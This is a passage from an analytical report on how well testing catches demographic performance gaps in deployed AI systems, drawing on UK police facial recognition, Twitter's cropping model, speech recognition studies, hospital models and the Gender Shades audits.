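The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. Sources give different reasons for the pause. Jennings reports that the force stopped that day because of the three false alerts, but later says it paused deployments to deal with the Cambridge findings. Essex Police mentions only the Cambridge findings. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reported that the force had paused "after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks".

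Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the ICO's audit. The audit is unlikely to be the only cause, because Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* points out that deployments had already stopped by the time it took place in November. The false alerts best explain when the pause began, and the Cambridge results may explain why it lasted for months.

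The force had already received the interim Cambridge results when it wrote the text that Kent Police later reused. In that text, the force said the results supported its threshold because false positives were so rare, and it did not mention ethnicity. If the interim results already showed the gap, the force overlooked it.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. According to a Corsight announcement reported by Biometric Update, the force has since carried out 22 deployments, scanned 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests without a false match. The lack of false matches is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the system still finds Black people more often.

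Corsight told the force that it had changed the algorithm to reduce the gap and was working on further improvements. Jennings gives no identification rates by ethnicity for the changed version. Repeating the Cambridge test would show whether the change worked. NPL's test would be easier to repeat, since the footage already exists. Once NPL had collected the footage in 2022, a laboratory could have run Corsight's software on it before Essex deployed the system. In the force's defence, NPL wasn't offering such tests to other forces at the time.

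### Kent adopts Essex's assessment

Kent Police plans to use the same software. Watkin (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, states openly that Kent is adopting Essex's model, policy and test evidence. Using another force's results for the same algorithm is acceptable, and much better than using results for a different one. But Kent's assessment, dated June 2026, copies much of an old version of Essex's text, often changing only the name of the force.

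| Subject | Essex, February 2026 | Kent, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts in Essex | Four | "The first and only" one, in October 2024 |
| Cambridge test | Black people identified more often | Interim results support the threshold |
| NPL's test of Corsight | Completed | "Ongoing" |
| Evidence of fairness by ethnicity | Tests of Corsight at 55 | NPL's findings at 0.6, which were for NeoFace |

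Anyone relying on Kent's version would therefore miss the main demographic finding about the system, which Essex had published three months earlier. Kent's version also contains the NeoFace threshold that Computer Weekly had criticised a year earlier.

Kent's record of consultations has the same problem. Most entries are marked "TBC for Kent" and followed by feedback from Essex. In one, Essex's ethics committee had concluded that using the system in Essex was in the public interest. In Kent's version, the conclusion is that it is in the public interest "to utilise LFR in Kent", although the date of the Kent meeting is still to be confirmed. Kent may well hold these meetings before it deploys anything, but its committee members should ask for the current evidence.

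### The Police National Database: ten years before the warning

Essex Police published unwelcome results and paused use of its system for several months. The Cognitec software, which searches custody photographs on the Police National Database, has a less reassuring history. Police began using it in 2014, and the Home Office tested it in 2022, but police chiefs learned that it was biased only in September 2024.

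They first had the threshold raised, which reduces false positives and the demographic gap in them. They had it lowered again after the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Officers had lost many leads, some of which could have solved serious crimes or identified missing people.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. For example, 1,000 searches could produce the same percentages in two ways.

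| | Mostly wrong matches at first | Mostly right matches at first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: right and wrong | 150 right, 410 wrong | 500 right, 60 wrong |
| Higher threshold: right and wrong | 130 right, 10 wrong | 135 right, 5 wrong |
| Right matches lost | 20 | 365 |
| Wrong matches avoided | 400 | 55 |

The higher threshold would have been an obvious improvement in the first case but would have made the system much less useful in the second. Police chiefs needed to sample the matches lost at the higher threshold and check how many were right for each demographic group before deciding that the loss was too great.

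Detection had worked by then, since the people in charge knew about the gap and had a setting that reduced it. But they had not committed in advance to how large a gap they would accept or how many leads they would give up to avoid it. Without that commitment, a visible loss of leads was always likely to outweigh mistakes that most of the victims didn't know about.

### Disclosure in December 2025

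The Home Office published NPL's results on 5 December 2025, the day it launched a consultation on police face recognition. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) issued a statement the same day. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* drew attention to how the government released the findings.

Police chiefs had known of the bias for about 15 months. At roughly 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about 375,000 in that time. The ICO complained that nobody had told it about the problem. In March 2026 its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, confirmed that the ICO was examining the issue, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

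The delay mattered because outsiders couldn't challenge a decision they didn't know about. A defence lawyer might have asked whether a false match had led police to a client. The regulator might have asked why the threshold went back down. It is unclear whether earlier publication would have changed that decision, but police chiefs would have had to defend it in public.

### Do human checks protect people from the bias?

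Police justify continuing to use the software on the grounds that it only suggests candidates. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator reviews any match the operator confirms, along with the other evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* reports that police are confident that training and working practices protect the public from the bias. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check this.

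HMICFRS published its findings on 11 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on results that they acted inappropriately. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred photographs and images with several faces.

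These failures don't show that human checks are useless, since the inspectors described the worst cases as few and operators must reject a great many wrong candidates. But the police had used these checks to justify tolerating a known gap, and the inspectors found that some investigators didn't understand their part in them. A photograph can also mislead a careful operator, because the software is designed to find people who look alike. Wilding and Booth describe how a man was arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after face recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

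Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers had treated face recognition results as evidence, and warned that if searches weren't logged, people might not know why they had become suspects. Pete Fussey, who has advised the police on face recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny. Ben Russell, who leads on the technology for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its potential.

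Police forces ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The share was 56% before police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same systems, but the 74% rate is no evidence that police have returned to a stricter setting. The figure would be much more useful if inspectors had checked a sample to see how many matches were correct in each ethnic group.

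### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm to replace Cognitec's. The problem remained at the time of the inspection, when inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week before their findings came out, the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

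A new algorithm gives the Home Office a second chance to detect demographic gaps before deployment. It should publish results for each demographic group before police start using the software. It should also decide in advance what will happen if the new algorithm produces fewer possible matches than the old one, since police chiefs lowered the threshold last time when the number of matches fell.

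## What the track record shows about gaps found and missed

The two police systems are unusual because outsiders can compare what people knew before launch with what they learned later. Most organisations don't publish enough for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how often any of the checks finds performance gaps before deployment.

### The missing denominator

To calculate the share of real gaps that a check finds before deployment, researchers would have to count both the gaps it found and the gaps it missed. But developers have little reason to announce a gap they fixed before launch. A missed gap becomes public only if someone notices it and a journalist, researcher or court takes an interest.

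Suppose 100 systems have gaps, and the public hears about four gaps that checks found and 12 that they missed. Either good or bad checks could have produced that record.

| | Good checks | Bad checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps found before launch | 80 | 25 |
| Found gaps that developers publish | 4 | 4 |
| Gaps missed | 20 | 75 |
| Missed gaps that become public | 12 | 12 |
| Detection rate, judging by public cases | 25% | 25% |
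| True detection rate | 80% | 25% |

AI incident databases can't supply the missing numbers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 incidents of all kinds from three public databases with companies' filings to the US financial regulator. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the companies had reported only 33, or 1.7%. The databases rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that got none and contain too many about large, English-speaking organisations. A speech recogniser that fails speakers of a small dialect might never appear in them.

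A regulator could measure the detection rate, the share of gaps found before launch, by requiring developers to register each test before they run it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and to report the result even if they fix or abandon the system. An independent laboratory could then look for gaps the developers missed by testing a random sample of launched systems, including those that nobody had complained about. Estimating the detection rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 gaps, so the regulator would need to follow about 400 systems if one in four had a gap.

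Nobody has such data, so individual cases can help explain why checks fail but not how often they do.

### Twitter's two tests of one model

In 2018 Twitter began cropping users' photographs with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. The software centred each crop on the point with the highest score. If a photograph showed two people far apart, the preview could leave one of them out.

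Twitter tested its image-cropping model for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), testers put two faces from different demographic groups into one image, in random order, and recorded which face the model chose. They did this 200 times for each pair of groups and saw no racial or gender bias. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the model seemed to prefer lighter-skinned people. Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021).

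| | Test before launch | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | White with Black, Indian and Asian people; men with women | Black women, Black men, White women and White men, in all six pairings |
| Trials for each pairing | 200 | 10,000 |
| Margin of error from the number of trials | About ±7 points | ±1 point |
| Women chosen over men | No bias seen | 58% of the time |
| White people chosen over Black people | No bias seen | 54% of the time |

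A fair model would choose each group 50% of the time. If the model also chose White people 54% of the time in the first test, 200 trials would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting the preference. If it chose women 58% of the time, the chance would have been about 60%. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the racial difference. Software can pair photographs and record the results automatically, so the extra trials would have taken little work.

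The first test also had no separate comparison of Black and White women. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the model selected White women over Black women 57% of the time, but White men over Black men 52% of the time.

The measured bias also depended on how the photographs were scored, which running more trials wouldn't have fixed. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for White men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for White women shrank. One possible reason, which they call speculative, is that most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In a user's experiment with 92 pairs of faces on a white background, the model favoured Black people. A tester who used only one kind of background could easily get the direction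 of the bias wrong.

The margin of ±1 point also applies only to the photographs in the study. The smallest group had 213 people, so in 10,000 trials each of their photographs appeared about 47 times. Treating each person as a single observation widens the margin to roughly 3 points when comparing Black and White men and 4.5 points when comparing Black and White women. The preference for White women would probably appear with other photographs too, but the 2-point preference for White men might not.

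Strictly speaking, Twitter found unequal selection rather than a demographic performance gap, because neither of two people is the correct one to show in a crop. The case is still useful because sample sizes are rarely available for both a test that found nothing and a later test that found a difference. Twitter eventually stopped cropping standard photographs automatically, reasoning that people should make that decision themselves.

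### Speech recognition before and after 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, published by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues in March 2020, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. This rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The gap was as large when the researchers compared identical phrases, so the main cause was how the software handled the sound of people's speech rather than their choice of words.

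The average word error rate understates the practical difference between Black and White speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the software got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of White speakers'. The samples averaged 15 seconds long. Black speakers' word error rate was less than twice as high as White speakers', but they were more than ten times as likely to get a nearly useless transcript. A tester who knows that people will rely on the transcripts, for instance in a medical record, should therefore count the nearly useless ones as well.

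After considering the study, Microsoft (2022) acknowledged that its pre-release testing "had not accounted satisfactorily for the rich diversity of speech" across backgrounds and regions. The company brought in a sociolinguist, an expert on how speech varies between social groups, and concluded that such experts should join a project early. It also set out to collect data from more communities. A larger test would not have helped if it had still left out the people whom the software failed. Microsoft's *Speech-to-text fairness information* describes later assessments by age and gender, but does not list race among the groups compared.

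Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2020, but large gaps remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group on all nine.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
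|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five commercial systems, 2020 study | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3, 2026 study | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 2026 study | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The 2020 figures come from conversation and the 2026 figures from reading aloud, so the table is not a precise measure of progress. It still shows why a developer should publish each group's error rate, not just the gap between groups. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model in the study, but also the largest relative gap between Black and White speakers.

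OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had the smallest gap between Black and White speakers, and the difference could have been due to chance. A buyer who tested only those two groups would have missed a serious problem with Indian accents. The word error rate for Indian-accented speech was 17.6% with a small version of Whisper, 13.2% with a medium one and 19.0% with large-v3. About half of large-v3's errors were inserted words, sometimes in long repeated loops. A buyer who had tested the medium version and then upgraded to large-v3 would have needed to test again to find the higher error rate.

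Other studies suggest that developers can't rely on newer models to close the gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and measured the gap in each set between a standard US or British accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets. On one of those two, the gap had started growing again, and the newest system's gap of about 9 points was no smaller than the average for the whole period.

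Some new speech recognition systems were much worse than earlier ones for particular speakers. On one set of recordings, the word error rate for people whose English was influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the Whisper model released before it. Some loss of accuracy was unsurprising, because Meta had built MMS to recognise many more languages, not to be the most accurate in English. But the systems' results for mainstream US English were much more stable.

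One likely reason is that developers rarely test on a range of accents. Metzger and colleagues found 61 evaluations on English speech in the technical reports for these systems. Only 12 used data intended to represent a range of accents, and the reports for three models included none. Mainstream US English always featured. A developer would therefore notice if a new model became worse at transcribing American newsreaders, but might not notice the same problem with Ugandan speakers.

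A test can also break errors down by features of speech. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers for two common features of African American English, shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, whereas a shortened ending mostly affected the transcription of that one word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Developers could therefore include both features in their regular tests, so that a lower average error rate doesn't hide these effects.

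Testing only the groups already known to face a gap may miss gaps that affect other groups. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four commercial products from 2022. IBM's product had a 21% error rate for both Black and White speakers, but 35% for Mexican American speakers. A tester who only repeated the 2020 comparison of Black and White speakers would have seen no gap in it. Each group had only four speakers, which is too few for a reliable estimate, but the result justifies a larger test.

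### How often anyone checks

Hospitals use predictive models, for example, to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate or need to return. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) surveyed US hospitals about whether they evaluate these models. The percentages below are for hospitals that use predictive models.

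| What the hospital evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias in at least some models | 73% | 74% |

In the 2023 survey, nearly three-quarters of hospitals had checked at least one of their models for bias, but less than half had checked all or most of them. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, summarising a study of the survey, reported that less than half of hospitals had evaluated their models for bias, which is true by the stricter measure. Bias checking grew between 2023 and 2024 almost entirely because hospitals checked more of their models, while the share that checked any barely changed.

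These figures probably give too favourable a picture of testing before deployment. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, and they described their own practices. Another 21% of those using predictive models didn't know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. A hospital could also have answered "yes" after evaluating a model that was already in use, or after comparing only men and women. The survey results don't include the gaps that hospitals found, so they don't show how well the evaluations worked.

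Large hospitals, urban hospitals and those in hospital groups were more likely to evaluate models on their own patients. A small rural hospital may have too few patients from some demographic groups for a useful test, even if it has the staff to run one. It could pool its results with those of similar hospitals that use the same model.

Buyers of AI medical devices often can't tell from the public summaries who took part in the tests. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and 81.6% did not report their ages. A manufacturer may have tested a device on a wide range of people without reporting it, but a hospital can't assume so and should ask for error rates by group before it buys.

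### What helps people find problems

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein et al., 2019) reports interviews with 35 people who worked on commercial AI products and a survey of another 267. Teams often learned about serious fairness problems only after launch, from customers or the press. Many did not know which groups to examine, and some lacked the demographic labels to examine them. Because these findings come from practitioners' accounts, they don't show how many gaps teams missed, but they are consistent with what happened at Twitter and Microsoft.

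Checklists may help a team remember to ask about fairness. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed one with 48 practitioners. The practitioners thought a checklist could give individuals a formal way to raise concerns, but warned that it could also become a box-ticking exercise. The researchers didn't test whether teams with the checklist found more gaps than teams without one.

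The evidence about how to prevent biased predictions is better. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, reminders about bias and technical advice. Better training data made the largest difference. Women and engineers from ethnic minorities did not write less biased algorithms than their colleagues. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved the results.

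That finding is a good argument for a varied team, but it doesn't justify expecting one member to notice every problem that affects people like them. It also concerns how engineers build a system, whereas an experiment on detection would give people a finished system and test whether they could find its gaps. Johnson and colleagues' study of slice discovery came closer to this, but it did not involve demographic groups.

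Outsiders can test for groups that a company has overlooked. In August 2021, Twitter offered prizes to people who could find harms in its cropping model. Twitter's own study had concentrated on race and sex. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry showed that the model also favoured slimmer and younger faces. Another entry showed that it rarely selected people with white hair, and a third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Entrants also considered veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities.

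Twitter believed that people's own experience had helped them find these problems. That is plausible, but the contest can't separate the effect of experience from that of having many more people look. A fair comparison would have given an equal number of Twitter employees the same time and instructions. The contest also took place three years after the model's launch. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that the company chose a relatively unimportant algorithm that users could already test, and offered only $7,000 in prizes for five winners.

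No published experiment appears to have compared ethics review, impact assessment and red-teaming on the same flawed system. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by taking a face recognition system with a known demographic performance gap and randomly assigning teams to review its documents, complete an assessment form or attack the system. Some teams in each group would get a system with no substantial gap, to count false alarms. A team would succeed if it identified the affected group, the type of error and the approximate size of the gap.

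With 20 teams using each method on the flawed system, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 40%. An ethics committee can't measure a gap by reading documents, so the researchers should also record whether each team asked for the right test.

### When a fair result doesn't last

A team can run a large test on the right groups and still get a result that doesn't apply where people use the system. This can happen in medical imaging. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays and other images. Such models can often infer a patient's age, sex or race from an image and use it as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients at one hospital, the model may diagnose it partly by estimating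 the patient's age.

The researchers used several methods to correct the resulting gaps, and these worked on data from the same source as the training data. But models that were fair there were often not fair on data from other hospitals, where the relationship between disease and demographic traits could differ. Models that contained less information about patients' demographic traits tended to do better at new hospitals. A hospital choosing between two products therefore needs results from its own patients, or from patients very like them, as well as the gaps measured where the developers tested the products.

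Recording conditions can have a similar effect on speech recognition. Ginjala and colleagues found two cases in which the gap between accents widened in ways that a test on clean recordings would have missed. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest relative gap on clean recordings, but with moderate background noise its word error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian-accented speech and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian-accented speech. With Whisper-small, the smallest Whisper model in the study, inserting a silence a quarter as long as the recording increased the ratio between the worst and best accents from about 3 to 15.

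Very poor recordings often had the opposite effect. When the researchers blanked out 30% of the audio, the relative gaps between ethnic groups shrank on every model, because error rates became high for everyone. A tester who used only very poor recordings could therefore conclude that a model was fairer than it would be in normal use. A sensible test covers several levels of noise, including the level users will usually have.

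*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam tested an early version and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reduced the gap by changing the weight of different cases in the training data. This is one of the few published cases in which a check found a demographic performance gap before deployment and the developers acted on it.

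The city then tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The city had also consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the project for reasons beyond error rates. After the pilot, the city abandoned the model.

A gap can appear in this way even if the model stays the same. Suppose a welfare model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants with irregular incomes and 5% of those with regular incomes, whatever their sex. In the test data, 20% of both women and men have irregular incomes, so the model wrongly flags 8% of each. Among pilot applicants, 60% of the women have irregular incomes, but still 20% of the men. The model now wrongly flags 14% of women and 8% of men. This example is invented and isn't meant to explain what happened in Amsterdam, but it shows why a team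 should compare the people in its test data with the people who will use the service.

### What pilots and monitoring add

A staged pilot lets an organisation repeat its tests on a limited number of real cases before it expands the system. The safest version is a silent trial, in which the system makes predictions but staff don't see them. A welfare office, for example, would choose its investigations as usual and later compare the results with the model's predictions. If the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, the office would learn this before the model had affected anyone.

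A silent trial also makes the results easier to interpret, because doctors can't respond to the model's warnings. In normal use, if a model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning may look like a false alarm. If doctors respond to warnings about White patients more often than to those about Black patients, the model could appear to produce more false alarms for White patients even if it is equally accurate for both.

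The organisation still needs to know which of the system's decisions were correct. A welfare office that investigates only the people its model flags can measure how many of the flags were wrong, but it can't tell how many people the model should have flagged and didn't, or how that number differs between groups. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of the remaining applicants. Essex Police had a similar problem when it looked for bias among people who had triggered alerts, because that group excluded the people its cameras had missed.

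Pilots also need enough people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-flag rates of 1% and 2%, an office would need about 2,300 honest applicants from each group. If only 50 people from the smaller group applied each month, the pilot would take nearly four years.

Monitoring can continue long after launch, but people will experience the errors in the meantime. It is most useful for finding problems that didn't exist when the system was first tested, such as those caused by a new version of the model or a change in who uses it. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 79% of the US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 monitored or evaluated at least some of them after launch, and 58% did so for all or most. By contrast, Twitter used a model for two years before user complaints led to a test large enough to find the differences between demographic groups.

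Before the pilot starts, the organisation should decide how large a gap would stop the expansion and who has the authority to stop it. Once the system is in use, the organisation should repeat the comparison after every change to the model or threshold, and often enough to notice changes in the people it serves. For a small group, it can combine results from several months, as long as the system hasn't changed during that time.

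## Whether the gaps are failures of development practice or of design

When a test or pilot finds a demographic performance gap, the people responsible have to decide what to change. If the gap is a failure of practice, building, testing and maintaining the same design with due care would have prevented it, so they can keep the design and do the work properly. In a design failure, the gap follows from the specification, such as the choice of camera, threshold, categories or task, and more careful work on the same specification won't remove it.

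### Four hard cases

A gap is a failure of design if it would still be there after a careful team built the system again from the same specification. Otherwise, it is a failure of practice. The answer depends on how much the specification fixes. If a police contract asks for "face search software", a careful supplier could choose an algorithm with a smaller gap, so choosing a worse one is a practice failure. If the contract names a specific version of a product, no supplier could follow it and avoid that product's gap, so the failure is in the design. It helps to agree on which document counts as the specification before arguing about blame, and to treat everything it leaves open as practice.

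| Case | What careful work could change | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated software version | The version | Practice, as far as the current version has a smaller gap |
| A camera that underexposes dark skin | The lighting and exposure settings | Practice if these solve the problem, design if the specified sensor can't cope |
| One face-match threshold for everyone | The algorithm, but not the rule | Design, unless a better algorithm makes the gap disappear |
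| A gender classifier with two categories | Its accuracy for women and men | Practice for darker-skinned women, design for non-binary people |

A single threshold creates a gap when one group's similarity scores tend to be higher than another's. Even a small difference matters, because false matches come from the highest scores. Suppose scores for pairs of different men follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and scores for pairs of different women have the same spread but an average of 0.5. At a threshold of 4, the software falsely matches about 1 in 31,600 pairs of men and 1 in 4,300 pairs of women, so the false match rate is about seven times as high for women.

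The owner could equalise these rates by setting a threshold of 4.5 for women, but the software would then miss more women. It would also have to estimate an unknown person's sex before searching. A better algorithm might instead lower both groups' false scores so far below the threshold that the difference no longer matters.

The gender classifier has failures of both design and development practice. If its only categories are "female" and "male", it is wrong about every non-binary person, however many photographs its developers collect. A test that uses the same two labels can't count these errors because it has no correct answer to compare them with. The high error rates for darker-skinned women in Gender Shades were a failure of development practice, since the companies soon reduced them without adding a category.

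### The follow-up to Gender Shades

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the same three companies' products on the Gender Shades photographs in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

| Gap between the worst and best groups | May 2017 | August 2018 |
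|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

This is some of the best evidence for failures of development practice. Two of the companies removed around 90% of the gap in little over a year, with the same task, categories and test photographs, so darker skin and uneven photo quality had not made such large gaps unavoidable. The companies credited more varied training data, but they didn't publish enough for outsiders to separate its effect from that of other changes.

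IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only results in which the software was at least 99% confident. A customer who accepted every answer would have had the higher error rate, so the error rate depended on the confidence threshold as well as the model.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. Public criticism may have pushed the three named companies to act, but nobody had measured the other two in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The companies could also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the benchmark. The improvement was in gender classification, so it doesn't show that any company's face recognition improved.

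### Old and new software for police searches

For face recognition, the nearest equivalent is the software that British police use to search custody photographs. When NPL published its results in December 2025, the Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, from 2020, while the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades since 2020 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias.

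NIST's tests partly support the company. The false match rate (FMR) for the group with the highest rate, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with Cognitec's 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with its 2024 one. But that is still more than 150 times the overall FMR of 0.003% at which NIST normally sets the threshold. An update would probably have reduced the gap in police searches without removing it. The size of the reduction is unknown because NPL's published test covers only version 5.5.

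Like the British police, police in New South Wales, Australia, fell behind. They licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it in 2025 without giving an official reason.

The Home Office chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia for its new national service. NPL tested it with data and methods that the Home Office's *Summary* describes as "similar, but not identical" to those in the Cognitec test. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches with a true match and returned nobody in the searches without one. With no errors, there was no demographic variation, and NPL considered the algorithm equitable in that range.

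NPL found that the algorithm's performance differed between demographic groups at some settings. At a threshold of 7727, the software identified 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. At a threshold of 2010, people under 42 had significantly more false positives than older people.

The low thresholds allow a fairer comparison with Cognitec because both algorithms make errors at those thresholds. The table shows their false positive identification rates (FPIR).

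| Algorithm and threshold | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| Idemia, 1860 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 7.8% |

In the lower two rows, the rate for Black women is about 24 times that for White men with Cognitec's software, but only twice as high with Idemia's. Both algorithms did the same job, searching custody photographs with a single threshold for everyone, so the larger gap wasn't inevitable. Whoever chose and maintained the old system could have done better, although the public evidence doesn't show when a comparable algorithm first went on sale.

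The perfect result may not hold in actual police use. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 1860 to 2343 cut the FPIR from 10% to 1%. If it kept falling at that rate, a threshold of 3500 would give an FPIR of about 0.004% with 180,000 photographs. With the 19 million on the Police National Database, the FPIR would be about 0.4% if the algorithm compares each photograph separately. Blurred CCTV images would also lower the scores of true matches, which could again force police to choose between more false matches and more missed ones. The Home Office says it will monitor the service's accuracy and equitability in use.

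### A free component that missed dark faces

A gap can also come from a part of the system that nobody thought worth testing. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested whether two kiosks that photograph travellers were ready for wide use. One kiosk failed to get a usable photograph of 2 of the 624 volunteers, and the other failed with 44.

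The researchers used an instrument to measure each volunteer's skin tone. Allowing for other traits, they estimated that the worse kiosk would fail for 8.0% of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% of people with the lightest. It also failed more often for older people and people wearing glasses or a head covering.

Before software can compare a face, it has to find the face in the picture. The worse kiosk did this with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library that developers download hundreds of thousands of times a day. To check whether that method was the cause, the researchers ran three free face detectors on the photographs from the better kiosk and on carefully posed photographs of the same volunteers.

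| Face detector | Faces missed, kiosk photographs | Faces missed, posed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older method | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Dlib, another free library | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| A newer neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the kiosk photographs, OpenCV's older face detector had an estimated failure rate of 24.3% for the darkest skin and 0.3% for the lightest. The neural network found every face in the same photographs, and its files had been available to download since at least 2018. Because only the detector changed, this is close to a direct test of whether a different detector would have prevented the gap. Unless the specification required the older detector, the gap was mostly a failure of development practice. The older detector did not reproduce the kiosk's higher failure rate for older people, so something else in the kiosk probably contributed to that.

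A developer who tested the detector only on the posed photographs would have seen an error rate of 0.3% and could have missed the problem. The kiosks were already in limited use, but the test identified the affected group, the type of error and the size of the gap before the wider launch, which few published tests have done.

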